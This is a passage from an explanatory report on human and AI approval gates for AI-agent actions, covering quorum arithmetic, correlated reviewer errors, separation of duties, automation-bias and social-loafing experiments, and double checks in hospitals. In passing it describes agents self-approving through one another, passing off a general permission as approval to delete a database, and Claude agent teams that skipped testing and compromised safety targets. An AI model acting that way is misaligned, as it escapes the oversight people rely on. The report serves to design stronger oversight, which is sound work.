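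One common cause of error is a shared screen. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* notes that approval prompts show commands rather than their effects on files. In a rough comparison based on the study of approval screens by Hossain and colleagues, two reviewers with the conventional prompt under a 2-of-2 rule would approve 30% of harmful requests and 84% of legitimate ones, even if they erred independently. One reviewer with the best screen approved 24.2% of harmful requests and 85.8% of legitimate ones, and took about as long as two people with the conventional prompt (33 seconds). A company that can make only one improvement should therefore probably fix the screen.

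An AI-written summary has a similar effect. If the agent checked the wrong server and reports that the database has no traffic, both administrators start from the same false statement. They may also have learned from the same training manual that anything ending in "_old" is safe to delete. The second administrator may also see the first one's verdict and go along with it, as the physicians in Sánchez's review did with wrong advice from a supposed expert.

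Some of these causes are easy to remove. The gate can hide the first verdict until the second reviewer has decided, and the second reviewer can query the database directly instead of reading the summary. This takes longer, and it won't help when both reviewers lack the same knowledge.

The 30% is an assumption. In this model it equals the correlation between the two reviewers' errors, which ranges from 0 for independent errors to 1 for identical errors, so a measured correlation can replace it. The best measurements come from AI models acting as judges, which makes them relevant to gates that accept an AI system as the second reviewer.

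Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to classify how pairs of sentences relate, and scored them against the majority of 100 human annotators. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% expected if their errors were independent. Choosing models from different companies helped little, and the three most correlated pairs each contained models from two different companies.

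Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two answers. The correlation between judges was 0.21 for ten judges built from five small open models and 0.56 for three leading models from different companies, although each of the three was right more than 90% of the time. Pairing a leading model with a small one lowered the correlation to 0.07, but the small models were much less accurate, and a mixed panel of eleven did slightly worse than the three leading models alone (91.5% against 93.3%).

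| Correlation between two reviewers | Source | Harmful requests approved under 2-of-2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Independence | 4% |
| 0.21 | Small open models, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim | 7.4% |
| 0.30 | Assumed above | 8.8% |
| 0.39 | Nine models, Kohli | 10.2% |
| 0.56 | Three leading models, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim | 13.0% |

None of these models was judging an agent's actions, so the table shows only how much correlation could matter. People may do better than the models. Kohli estimates that panels of human annotators are about twice as independent, which implies a correlation of roughly 0.08 to 0.16 and wrongful approvals of 5% to 7%. However, the answer key was the annotators' majority vote, so a mistake that most of them shared would have counted as correct. They also worked alone, without seeing an AI summary or a colleague's verdict.

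Correlation between reviewers' errors matters even more when the reviewers are good. If each approves 5% of harmful requests and their errors are independent, both approve the same harmful request 0.25% of the time. A correlation of 0.3 raises that to 1.7%, nearly seven times as much.

A quorum may also raise each reviewer's error rate. The same staff must read twice as many requests, and *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that sending more actions to a tiring reviewer can make a system less safe. Reviewers may also make less effort because they know a colleague is checking, which psychologists call social loafing. A 2-of-2 quorum would do no better than one fresh reviewer if each person's approval rate on harmful requests rose from 20% to 45% with independent errors, or to 36% with a correlation of 0.3. The 36% rate is below the 40% in Yan's study, so it isn't far-fetched.

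### When an approver doesn't answer

With a quorum of two, a request can expire even if one administrator answers in time. If each administrator answers before the timeout with probability 0.9, independently of the others, two administrators both answer in time 81% of the time. With three administrators, at least two answer in time 97.2% of the time.

A fail-closed gate passes a request only if the required reviewers answer in time and approve it. Each reviewer does so with probability 0.9 × 0.95 = 85.5% for a sound request and 18% for a harmful one.

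| Rule, with 90% of reviewers answering in time | Harmful requests approved | Sound requests refused or expired |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 18% | 14.5% |
| 2-of-2 | 3.2% | 26.9% |
| 2-of-2, with a substitute if one doesn't answer | 3.9% | 12.3% |
| 2-of-3 | 8.6% | 5.7% |
| 3-of-4 | 2.0% | 10.3% |

A plain 2-of-2 rule blocks more than a quarter of sound requests, mostly because a reviewer is away. Adding a third reviewer fixes this, but it also lets two reviewers outvote a colleague who refused, which raises wrongful approvals to 8.6%. If the gate instead calls in a substitute only for a reviewer who hasn't answered, and treats any refusal as final, it recovers most of the lost requests and lets through almost no additional harmful ones.

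Silence should count against approval, with *k* fixed in advance. Counting only the votes that arrive would prevent an absent administrator from holding things up, but 2-of-2 would become 1-of-1 whenever somebody is away, and wrongful approvals would roughly double to 6.8%. An attacker who waits until one administrator is on holiday would face a single reviewer and succeed 20% of the time.

Spare reviewers help only if they are available at different times. If all three administrators keep the same hours, so that either everyone answers or nobody does, a 2-of-3 quorum is met 90% of the time, the same as 2-of-2. A spare reviewer in another time zone therefore helps more than one in the same office.

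Waiting for a second approval also gives the first more time to become outdated. *OpenPort Protocol* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a specification for software that sits between agents and a company's applications, includes an optional check for this. The software takes a fingerprint of the database's state when the agent makes the request, computes it again just before running the command, and blocks the command if the two differ. The reviewers must then approve again.

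### Reviewers who reason about each other

So far each reviewer has approved what looks sound and refused what doesn't. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998), in *Convicting the Innocent*, modelled jurors who also think about how the others will vote. Under a unanimity rule, one juror's vote changes the verdict only if every other juror has voted to convict. A juror with doubts may reason that, in that case, the others must all have seen signs of guilt, and so vote to convict too. Feddersen and Pesendorfer showed that unanimity can then produce high rates of both wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals, and that a larger jury may convict the innocent more often.

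Approving a request corresponds to convicting, and our example shows the same effect when a harmful action costs $5,000. By the cost rule, an administrator should refuse any request with more than a 3.8% chance of being harmful. Of 10,000 requests, 80 harmful ones and 495 sound ones will look wrong to a given administrator. If that administrator decides alone, they should put the chance of harm for such a request at 14% and refuse it. Under 2-of-2, their decision matters only if the other administrator approves, which leaves 16 harmful requests and 470 sound ones. The chance of harm among those is 3.3%, so the administrator should approve despite their doubts.

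They can't both do this every time, because then a colleague's approval would carry no information. With these numbers, the model reaches a point where neither can do better by changing course alone when each administrator overrides their doubts about 4% of the time, which raises wrongful approvals from 4% to 5.6%. If three must agree, each overrides their doubts 35% of the time, and the gate approves 11% of harmful requests instead of the 0.8% its designer expected. With four, it approves 14%.

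A 3-of-3 rule is too strict for a $5,000 loss, so these administrators aren't being careless when they override some of their doubts. Doing so reduces the average cost of errors from $29 to $24 per request. Under a 2-of-3 rule, the average cost is only $7, and they have no reason to override any doubts. With a $50,000 loss, they have no reason to do so until four people must agree. The practical lesson is to avoid requiring more approvals than the stakes justify.

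Sah and Stiglitz concluded that reviewers should follow their own judgement, whatever their colleagues do, provided each approves at least half of good projects and at most half of bad ones. But their proof compares this only with voting against one's own judgement. It leaves out approving everything, on the grounds that the organisation would do better to shrink the committee. An administrator can't change the size of the quorum, so approving everything remains an option.

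There is some evidence that people vote this way. In *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000), groups of three or six made a decision like a jury's. When the decision had to be unanimous, a large fraction of participants voted for the equivalent of conviction even though their own information pointed to innocence. But the groups' final decisions did not match the theory.

Probably few reviewers of AI actions reason like this. They would need a good idea of how often requests are harmful and how often their colleagues err, and most companies measure neither. Reviewers seem more likely to use a cruder version, deciding not to hold things up because the other reviewer seems happy.

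The two administrators can also talk to each other, unlike the jurors in the basic model. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* responds to that model with one that allows communication and mistrials, and approval gates usually have something like both. An administrator with doubts can ask whether the other checked the last write, and the developer can resubmit a refused request. But talking first makes it easier for one reviewer to copy the other, so the gate should record both verdicts before the discussion and let the reviewers change them afterwards.

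### Who may approve

A quorum sets how many people must approve a request, while separation of duties limits who can approve it. The requester cannot approve it, and a person and the agent they instructed count as one party. GitHub has a rule of this kind for code that a developer asked its agent to write. The rule works only if the agent cannot approve anything with its own credentials.

The two rules protect against different things. If the developer is honest and as careful as the other approvers, replacing them with an outside reviewer leaves wrongful approvals at 20%. Excluding the developer matters when they want the request approved regardless, or when an attacker has taken over their account. The table shows how often a harmful request is approved in each case, assuming approvers' errors are independent.

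| Rule | Everyone honest | Attacker has the developer's account | Attacker has one administrator's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| One approver, developer allowed | 20% | 100% | 100% |
| One approver, developer excluded | 20% | 20% | 100% |
| 2-of-3, developer is one of the three | 10.4% | 36% | 36% |
| 2-of-3, developer excluded | 10.4% | 10.4% | 36% |

Separation of duties doesn't protect against a stolen administrator account, but a quorum forces the thief to steal a second account or fool a second person. Neither rule helps much if the attacker controls what all the approvers see, as happened to the signers at the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit.

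OpenPort formally requires that an agent's access credentials not be enough to approve a high-risk change. An agent's request to change data becomes a draft that has no effect until a human operator approves it. If nobody responds, the draft does not run, though it has no expired state and could wait forever. As an exception, a company can open a limited period in which the agent's actions run without approval. High-risk actions then need a written justification, but it arrives with the agent's own request.

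OpenPort uses separate credentials for agents and approvers, but the company has to make sure that different people hold them. A developer who also has an operator's login could approve their own agent's draft. The log records both the account the agent used and the operator who approved the draft, so a company could add a check that they differ. But agents often use a service account that belongs to no one, in which case the check would always pass. To prevent self-approval, the gate also needs a record of who gave the agent its task.

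*ContextNest* (Sulpovar, Konsynski and colleagues, 2026) separates authors from approvers, but for the documents that agents read rather than the actions they take. The author of a draft can't publish it, even if they are entitled to review other people's work. The server enforces this rule, so modifying the user interface can't bypass it. But the rule applies only in "governed" mode. In the default mode, the software approves new documents as soon as someone creates them.

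Read literally, the ContextNest rule also has a gap, because it compares the approver with the author of only one version. If Ana writes a policy and Ben then corrects a comma, Ben is the author of the new version, and Ana can approve a text that is almost entirely hers. A stricter rule would exclude everyone who has contributed since the last approved version. Sulpovar and colleagues also state that their design does not address the threat of a reviewer approving false information. A quorum is meant to catch that kind of honest error, but their rule requires only one approver.

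Other designs aim to prove who approved an action. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, argue that an approval adds a second layer of security only if somebody who has compromised the agent can't produce it. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) describes a credential that records separately whether an agent is acting within limits a person set earlier and whether a person approved this particular action. The second record must carry the approver's own signature. Without that distinction, an agent could pass off a general permission to tidy up old systems as approval to delete a database.

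Using another agent as the reviewer doesn't necessarily satisfy the separation-of-duties rule. Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, cites a warning that separation of duties turns into self-approval when agents can route approvals through one another. If the developer controls both agents, the developer and the agents are a single party.

A company can combine the two rules. In an example from *Provable Compliance* (2026), a file of bank payments needs two approvers, and the software checks each approver's identity and authority separately. It permits payment only after both approvals refer to the same hash of the file. The company would also want to exclude whoever prepared the file from approving it.

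Excluding the requester can make approval less informed and slower. The developer who ran the move to the new system may be the only person who knows about the forgotten service, and an outside administrator may approve the deletion because nothing on the screen looks wrong. The gate can include a written statement from the developer about what still uses the database, without counting it as a vote. In a company with two technical staff, the rule leaves one eligible approver, and every deletion waits while that person is on holiday. A one-person firm can't follow the rule without paying somebody outside, and may get more protection from a delay before deletion and a backup that the agent can't reach.

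## Laboratory experiments on pairs who check automated systems

The calculations for quorums mostly assume that a reviewer works just as hard when someone else is checking the same request. Psychologists have long had reason to doubt this, since social loafing affects mental as well as physical work. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, cites an experiment in which people watched a screen for brief flashes and made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as they did alone.

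Experiments on pairs usually count a machine's mistake as caught if either person notices it. A 2-of-2 approval rule works the same way, because either reviewer can stop the action. A false alarm in these experiments corresponds to a wrongful refusal.

### Two people watching at once

*Automation bias and errors* (Skitka and colleagues, 2000) compared individuals with two-person crews. The NASA report details what appears to be the same experiment. Its 144 students flew a simulated flight, 48 of them alone and 96 in pairs. They kept an aircraft symbol on target with a joystick, watched a map and some gauges, and pressed a button when an event needed a response. An automated aid announced most events but missed six and gave six false instructions. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the map and gauges were always accurate. In each pair, the pilot pressed all the buttons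 while the co-pilot helped watch the map and gauges and worked through multiplication problems.

On average, crews missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six false instructions. Adding a second person had no detectable effect on either number. If two people had watched independently, and either could have prevented a mistake, pairs should have missed about 0.6 events and followed about 1.8 false instructions. An experiment of this size would almost certainly have detected an improvement that large, though it could have missed an improvement of half an error. Because the experiment recorded only what each crew did, we can't tell whether both people relaxed or the co-pilot was busy with the multiplication.

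The experiment also tested some remedies. Telling students that they must verify every instruction had no clear effect, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to each instruction on the screen. Crews who were taught about automation bias, including the two kinds of error and how to avoid them, followed 2.59 of the six false instructions, compared with 3.84 for those with ordinary training. But they missed as many unannounced events. This suggests that a banner telling administrators to check carefully will do little, and that even a good course may not help them notice a problem that nothing on the screen indicates.

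Later experiments measured each person's effort. In one by Domeinski and colleagues (2007), people monitored an automated system while doing other tasks, and some believed that a crewmate was monitoring it too. Those people checked the system less often and were more likely to miss its failures. *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, 2016) points out that two people who each check less might still check more between them than one person alone, so this result doesn't prove that a second person is useless. The 2007 experiment couldn't settle this because people working alone already performed close to the maximum.

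Cymek, Jahn and Manzey added up what both partners did. Their 36 participants, 35 of them students, ran a simulated chemical plant for about 48 minutes. They ordered chemicals by mental arithmetic, exchanged coolant and monitored an automated system that diagnosed the state of reaction chambers. To check a diagnosis fully, they had to click on two readings, and if they did nothing for five seconds, the chamber disappeared. Some participants had sole responsibility for the monitoring. The others shared it with a partner at the next workstation and were told that only the team's result would count.

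| | Diagnoses fully checked, out of 144 |
|---|---|
| One person working alone | 112 |
| One person with a partner | 85 |
| Both partners combined | 125 |

Two people working independently would have checked about 137 diagnoses between them at the solo rate and about 119 at the pairs' lower rate. The real pairs checked 125, close to the lower estimate, so reduced effort accounts for the shortfall. There is no sign that partners tended to skip the same diagnoses. The pairs also duplicated work, making 169 full checks to cover 125 diagnoses.

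The difference between 125 and 112 checks was small enough to be chance (*p* = 0.18), but that doesn't show that pairing has no benefit. A rough 95% confidence interval, calculated from the published statistics, runs from 6 fewer checks for the pair to 31 more. But people working alone checked slightly more as the session went on, while those with partners checked slightly less, and most of the pairs' early lead disappeared after the first two of twelve blocks. The automation never failed, so the experiment measured how often people checked, not how many mistakes they caught.

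People with partners reported feeling about as motivated as people working alone, so a company may learn little by asking its approvers whether they still try hard.

### The effect of individual feedback

People can loaf more easily when nobody can tell who did what. Cymek's *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) tested this in two experiments with a similar mixture of tasks. Some participants worked alone. Others had a partner, and expected either that only the team's performance would matter or that they would get feedback on their own performance afterwards.

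Participants who had a partner and expected no individual feedback made fewer checks and found 25% fewer automation failures than people working alone. The combined result of two such partners was no better than one person's. When participants with a partner expected individual feedback, they checked about as much as people working alone, and pairs found more failures than individuals.

A 25% loss would make a quorum much less effective. Suppose again that an administrator working alone refuses 80% of harmful requests. If each of two administrators catches a quarter fewer, each refuses only 60%, and a 2-of-2 rule lets through 16% of harmful requests instead of 4%. That is only slightly better than the 20% that a single administrator lets through, even though the company pays for two. If the administrators' errors also have a correlation of 0.3, the rule lets through 23%, which is worse than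 a single administrator.

Adding reviewers may not solve the problem. Cymek, Jahn and Manzey cite a calculation by Sagan (2004) in which each additional person makes everyone about 15% less reliable. In that calculation, crews of two or three still outperform one person, but larger crews eventually do worse.

Feedback is the best-supported remedy for loafing among people who check at the same time. However, the participants expected to receive it after only one session, and an administrator who has approved requests for a year without receiving any may stop expecting it.

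### One check after another

One approver usually answers before the other, and the software may show that answer to the second approver or hide it. Psychologists call the second check blinded if the first answer is hidden.

*Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) summarises an experiment by Cymek and Manzey (2022) that tested both arrangements in another chemical-production simulation. Participants checked the quality of chemicals alongside two other tasks. When the first inspector's ratings were hidden, neither inspector made less effort than someone working alone. When second inspectors could see the ratings of a highly reliable partner, they checked much less and found fewer defects. They didn't put the saved effort into the other task for which they alone were responsible. Still, pairs in both arrangements found more defects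 than individuals.

Cymek then tried a task with no competing work. Participants searched 320 simulated mammograms for the letter E, which was hidden in visual noise and easy to confuse with an F. They had to sharpen each image piece by piece with the mouse, and their mouse movements showed where they looked and for how long. One image in ten contained an E. A coloured frame put participants under mild time pressure.

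The first experiment had 60 participants and a blinded second check. The second had 57 participants and showed second inspectors marks that supposedly came from a partner. A script actually produced the marks, finding every E in the first three blocks of images and missing all nine in the last.

| Targets found, out of 9 | First marks hidden (average per block) | First marks shown (last block only) |
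|---|---|---|
| One person working alone | 3.6 | 3.2 |
| First inspector | 4.5 | 4.0 |
| Second inspector | 4.1 | 3.1 |
| Both inspectors combined | 6.4 | 6.1 |

In both experiments, the second inspector was well worth having. Pairs with a blinded check found 71% of targets, while individuals found 40%. Two people working independently at the solo rate would have found about 64%, so loafing did not lower these pairs' detection rate. Pairs did raise more false alarms, at 3.0 per pair over the 320 images compared with 1.6 per individual. In the second experiment, pairs raised 4.3 and individuals 1.6.

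Showing the marks changed how people worked. Second inspectors spent 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 for first inspectors and 7.6 for people working alone. Only the difference between first and second inspectors was clearly more than chance. First inspectors may have taken extra care because they knew somebody would see their results.

Cymek found neither arrangement clearly better, but the design weakens the comparison. In the last block, the second inspectors saw no marks, yet the combined score included targets found by real first inspectors whose work the second inspectors had never seen. The script also never marked a harmless area as a target. The experiment therefore shows that people can catch some of the targets a reliable partner misses, but not how a real pair performs when the second person sees everything the first has done.

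For an approval gate, hiding the first verdict is still the safer choice. It prevented a large drop in effort when people had other work, and it did no apparent harm in the mammogram task. The gate could also tell the first administrator that the second will see their verdict after both have decided. That might preserve the extra care first inspectors seemed to take, but none of these experiments tested it.

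Cymek cites evidence, including the study by Domeinski and colleagues, that people may work harder to make up for a poor partner. The second administrator may therefore be most likely to relax when the first has an excellent record, which is a problem for a company that puts its best reviewer first.

People can't loaf if they don't know they have a partner. The Association for Psychological Science's *Harnessing the Power of the Crowd Could Improve Screening Accuracy* describes experiments in which Corbett and Munneke combined the judgements of pairs of people who didn't know they were working together. This greatly improved detection in simulated airport and mammogram screening. A company could hardly keep a two-person approval rule secret from its approvers for long, but it could avoid telling them which requests will get a second check.

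### When a machine checks first

Some gates have software review a request before a person does. In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) tested a similar arrangement with 42 students who searched images of circuit boards for cracks, scratches and soldering faults. Half of them worked alone. The other half searched boards that a robot arm had supposedly already inspected and marked for defects. The robot marked every defect in the first three blocks of images, then missed five of the 24 defects in the fourth.

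Students working alone found 4.23 of those five defects on average (missing 15%), and students working after the robot found 3.30 (missing 34%). The evidence is fairly weak, because the published *p*-value of 0.029 seems to come from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.07.

Both groups uncovered about the same area of each board in about the same time. The researchers suggest that the robot's partners looked at the defects without taking them in. If so, a company can't detect the problem by measuring how long approvers keep a request open, or by making them scroll to the end before the "approve" button works.

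The robot was still useful. It had already marked 19 of the 24 defects in the last block, so the robot and the student together found about 22, while students working alone found about 19 per block. A good first filter can reduce total mistakes even if it makes the person who checks after it less attentive. But it is risky to count that person as a full second check, because they are weakest on the cases that the machine missed.

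### Teams of AI agents

If a gate accepts approval from AI systems, a company might try to form a quorum of several AI systems. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) give some reason for caution in *Aligning AI Teams*. They compared single agents with teams of nine, in which a project manager divided the work among eight coders. They did this with five of Anthropic's Claude models, using the same model for every agent in a team.

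In one task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions asked them to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 or less per patient. Meeting both goals was impossible, so the agents had to choose how much safety to give up. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the models, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and about 1 point with Sonnet 4.6.

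A second task was to recommend news articles while avoiding misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on this task, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17 points. A company therefore can't assume that a better model will make a safer team, or that a team that is safe on one task will be safe on another.

The researchers attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem for somebody else. This differs slightly from loafing, since a coder can work hard on its own module while nobody tests the whole program. The teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data or to fix the failures they found. Adjusting for these behaviours removed 84% of the sepsis gap but only 16% of the gap on the news task, so the explanation fits the sepsis task much better. Another Claude model identified the behaviours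 from transcripts. It had access to each run's outcome, which could have biased its judgements, although it had to support each one with a quotation.

The next table gives the average gain in safety score over an ordinary team, across all five models.

| Arrangement | Sepsis task | News task |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | +24 points | +12 points |
| Team with a group chat | +13 | +4 |
| Team with a safety lead | +26 | +2 |
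| Team with a safety document | +15 | +5 |
| Team with both lead and document | +32 | +9 |

The safety lead was one of the eight coders, responsible for the safety of the whole program and allowed to change any file. The document was a statement of safety requirements that the manager wrote before dividing up the work. The lead and the document together were the most reliable remedy, while the lead alone had almost no effect on the news task. A similar role, an independent ethics lead, also helped one model's teams write more ethical consulting proposals.

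Srinivasan and colleagues tried several remedies, but none reliably closed the gap. Some teams had an approval gate, so a coder couldn't finish a piece of work until a reviewer had approved it. The researchers tried separate reviewers, coders who reviewed each other, and review by the manager. They also tried telling reviewers to test the safety of the whole system, and telling every coder that they were personally responsible for safety.

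These agents were building software, and a higher safety score meant giving up some savings or readers. We can't infer from the results how often a second AI reviewer would wrongly approve deleting a database, but they show that several approvals can protect less than one agent responsible for the result. If a company moves its customer orders in forty steps, with an approval for each, it should also make someone responsible for the whole move. That person needs the power to stop or change any step, which an ordinary approver doesn't have.

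### What carries over to approval work

The human participants were mostly students, and experienced administrators might do better. But expertise doesn't remove the problem altogether. Skitka's report mentions a parallel study in which professional pilots in two-person crews still made errors of automation bias. No pilots in that study worked alone, so it can't show how much the second pilot helped.

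The kind of work probably matters more than the kind of person. Working in pairs helped little or not at all when people had to watch automation while doing other tasks, but it helped a great deal when they only had to search images. Most approvers are in the first situation, because requests interrupt their main jobs. The tasks differed in other ways too, so competing work may not fully explain the difference. Still, a company has some reason to set aside time for approvers to review requests.

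The longest session lasted about 90 minutes. Robohub's *do humans get lazier when robots help with tasks* reports that the circuit-board researchers expect a much greater loss of motivation in long, routine shifts with little feedback. They haven't yet tested this with skilled workers. The low stakes may have encouraged loafing, but the participants knew they were being studied, which tends to discourage it.

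In one respect, the experiments probably make a second reviewer look more useful than one would be in practice. Participants could always find the right answer by looking harder, since the gauges were accurate and the letter was somewhere in the image. Looking harder wouldn't help two administrators who share an uninformative screen.

The direction of the effect is more reliable than its size, so it would be a mistake for a company's risk model to treat the 25% loss from Cymek's 2018 experiments as a constant. A second approver is likely to add less than a calculation that assumes independence would predict if nobody can identify that approver's work and the approver can see that a trusted colleague has already said yes.

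Researchers have also proposed remedies that they haven't tested on pairs. Cymek suggests stressing each person's accountability, having trainees repeat the work of a fairly reliable but imperfect inspector, and planting fake targets. Airports already insert images of weapons into baggage scans so that screeners see threats more often. An approval gate could likewise insert fake harmful requests, as long as the software never runs them, even if both reviewers approve.

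Fake requests would also make individual feedback practical, because the company knows the right answer in advance and can show each administrator how many fakes they caught. But the fakes would add to the queue, and reviewers who learn to recognise them may not get any better at spotting harmful real requests.

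## Field studies of double review in hospitals and software teams

Hospitals and software teams have long had two people check the same work. Studies of this practice show what a second check catches and how much work it adds, over thousands of ordinary cases handled by trained checkers whose mistakes have consequences.

### Two radiologists, one mammogram

In Swedish and Danish breast screening, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. *AI-aided detection of malignant lesions in mammography screening* describes the procedure at one Swedish hospital group. Each radiologist independently labels the images "normal" or "suspected malignancy". Two radiologists, possibly the same two, then review the suspicious images and decide which women to call back for tests. Clearing a woman corresponds to approving a request, so a missed cancer is a wrongful approval and recalling a healthy woman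 is a wrongful refusal.

*Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population* covers 257,671 mammograms from southern Denmark. Two radiologists read each mammogram, and a third settled disagreements. The first reader alone caught 63.7% of the cancers diagnosed within two years, and the full procedure caught 73.9%. The share of healthy women recalled was nearly the same, at 2.2% for the first reader and 2.1% for the full procedure.

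The Danish procedure is a 2-of-3 rule in which the third reader sees only the cases on which the first two disagree. If all three readers were as accurate as the first and made independent errors, it would catch 70% of cancers and recall only 0.1% of healthy women. It actually caught somewhat more cancers and recalled far more healthy women. A harmless shadow that worries one radiologist probably worries others, and a third reader who knows that a colleague suspects cancer may lean towards recall. An approval gate with a tie-breaker might likewise reduce wrongful approvals without the large fall in wrongful refusals that independent errors would produce.

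### A second reader for the riskiest tenth

A Swedish trial tested whether every mammogram needs two readers. It randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to reading with AI support (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*). In the AI group, a program gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of examinations went to a single reader. The radiologists could see the score and, for the higher-scoring examinations, the program's marks on suspicious areas.

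| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Interval cancers are those that screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last one. The detection rates in the first row come from *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, which also reports a 44.2% reduction in screen-reading work. That is close to the 45% expected if one examination in ten gets two readings and the rest get one, since the average falls from two readings to 1.1.

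The rise from 73.8% to 80.5% probably overstates the benefit to patients. Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000, a difference that could be due to chance. So most of the additional cancers would not have been diagnosed within two years without AI. A later screening round would have caught some of them, and others might never have caused illness. The trial mainly tested whether interval cancers increased by more than 20%. The confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, just within that limit.

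The trial is still good evidence for matching the number of reviewers to the risk. The screening programme removed the second reader from nine in ten examinations and found no sign of harm. Fewer than one in a hundred of the women screened had cancer.

But the trial can't show what a second reader contributes, because the AI group had fewer readers and those readers also saw risk scores and marks. The marks may have helped a single radiologist more than a second reader would have. Researchers would need more groups to separate these effects, such as one radiologist without AI, or two radiologists with AI for every woman.

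Another Swedish trial, ScreenTrustCAD, is closer to an approval gate than studies of two people checking each other. It compared different combinations of readers on the same examinations, so its results can be used to estimate what a person adds as a second check on a machine. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that one radiologist plus AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists, and that AI alone found 2% fewer. Adding a radiologist to the AI therefore raised detection by about 6%.

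The same approach could make second approvals much cheaper. In the earlier example, having a second administrator check every request cost about $9,000 for each harmful action stopped. Suppose instead that software ranks 10,000 requests by risk and sends only the riskiest tenth to a second administrator, and that this tenth contains 80 of the 100 harmful requests. The second check then prevents about 13 wrongful approvals instead of 16, but it adds only 44 wrongful refusals instead of 470, and the cost falls to about $1,100 per harmful action stopped. If a harmful action costs $5,000, even a crude risk score is good enough, because the second check pays for itself when the riskiest tenth contains at least 18 of the 100 harmful requests.

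This calculation assumes that reviewers are equally accurate on high-scoring and low-scoring requests. But a harmful request that looks routine may get a low score and also fool the single administrator who reads it. Screening programmes can measure how often the software and the radiologist both miss a cancer, because biopsies and later diagnoses reveal those cases, but a company often never learns which approvals were mistakes.

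### Two nurses, one dose

Many hospitals require two nurses to check certain medicines before one of them gives the dose. Koyama, Maddox and colleagues (2020), in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, reviewed 13 studies and found too little evidence to say that double-checking reduces errors. They rated only three as good. One of these, covering 1,058 doses in a Finnish hospital, linked double-checking to 56% lower odds of an error. In another, pairs of nurses treated a simulated patient, and 33% of the double-checking pairs caught a planted wrong dose, compared with 9% of the single-checking pairs. That difference could be due to chance, and the two groups handled different drugs. The third measured only whether nurses followed the rule.

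The largest study in the review covered 129,234 doses on three geriatric wards. It found 2.98 errors per 1,000 doses with one nurse and 2.12 with two, but it relied partly on voluntary incident reports, which miss most errors.

The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), an American patient-safety organisation, responded to the review in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers*. ISMP agrees that good studies are scarce, but still recommends independent double checks if hospitals use them selectively.

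Hospitals may require independent checks without getting them. *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook, Li and colleagues, 2020) reports direct observations of 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses to children in a Sydney hospital. For most medicines, the hospital's policy required the second nurse to check independently, and it included a flow chart showing how. Of the 3,563 doses that needed a double check, only 36 (1%) got an independent one. Another 92.5% got a "primed" check, in which the first nurse told the second something about what to expect, such as the name of the drug. The remaining 6.5% got an incomplete check or none.

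Observers recorded 72 errors per 100 doses with a double check and 71 per 100 without. "Error" here includes any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy, and one dose could involve several. After adjusting for differences between patients, nurses and conditions, Westbrook and colleagues found no clear effect on the number of errors or their potential severity. However, only 231 doses lacked a full double check, and the confidence interval runs from 35% lower odds of an error to 21% higher, so the study can't rule out a modest benefit.

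Optional checks gave a different result. Nurses chose to double-check 416 of the 1,577 doses for which the policy made checking optional. The checked doses had 29 errors per 100, compared with 37 per 100 for the others, and the adjusted odds of an error were 29% lower. The least experienced nurses asked for these checks most often, perhaps because they asked when they were unsure. Nurses were also less likely to ask while multitasking, so unhurried conditions may explain part of the difference, even though the analysis tried to adjust for that.

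Training nurses to follow the policy might not be enough to address the 1% figure. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* lists frequent interruptions, heavy workloads and the lack of a second nurse among the obstacles, and training removes none of these. Westbrook and colleagues describe a cancer centre in Singapore that tried to make its checks independent again after they had turned into a "ritualistic chant". When this failed, the centre made the checks optional. Reported errors did not increase, though there were fewer than ten a year before and after the change.

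In a 2026 simulation with 82 nurses, single checks caught 66.3% of planted errors and independent double checks caught 77.7%. Double checks would have caught about 89% if the two checkers' misses had been unrelated. Only nurses with at least five years' experience benefited from double checking. Less experienced nurses did worse as the first of two checkers than alone, which fits the laboratory evidence on social loafing.

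The Sydney study also found that the second nurse spent an average of 6.4 minutes on each check, or 107 hours per 1,000 doses, not counting the time taken to find that nurse. For the whole hospital, this cost about A$2.7 million a year. Each check cost about A$5.90 (a little over US$3) in wages. The earlier assumption of $5 for a second approval is therefore realistic for a short review, although database administrators are usually paid more than nurses.

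### Code review when AI writes the code

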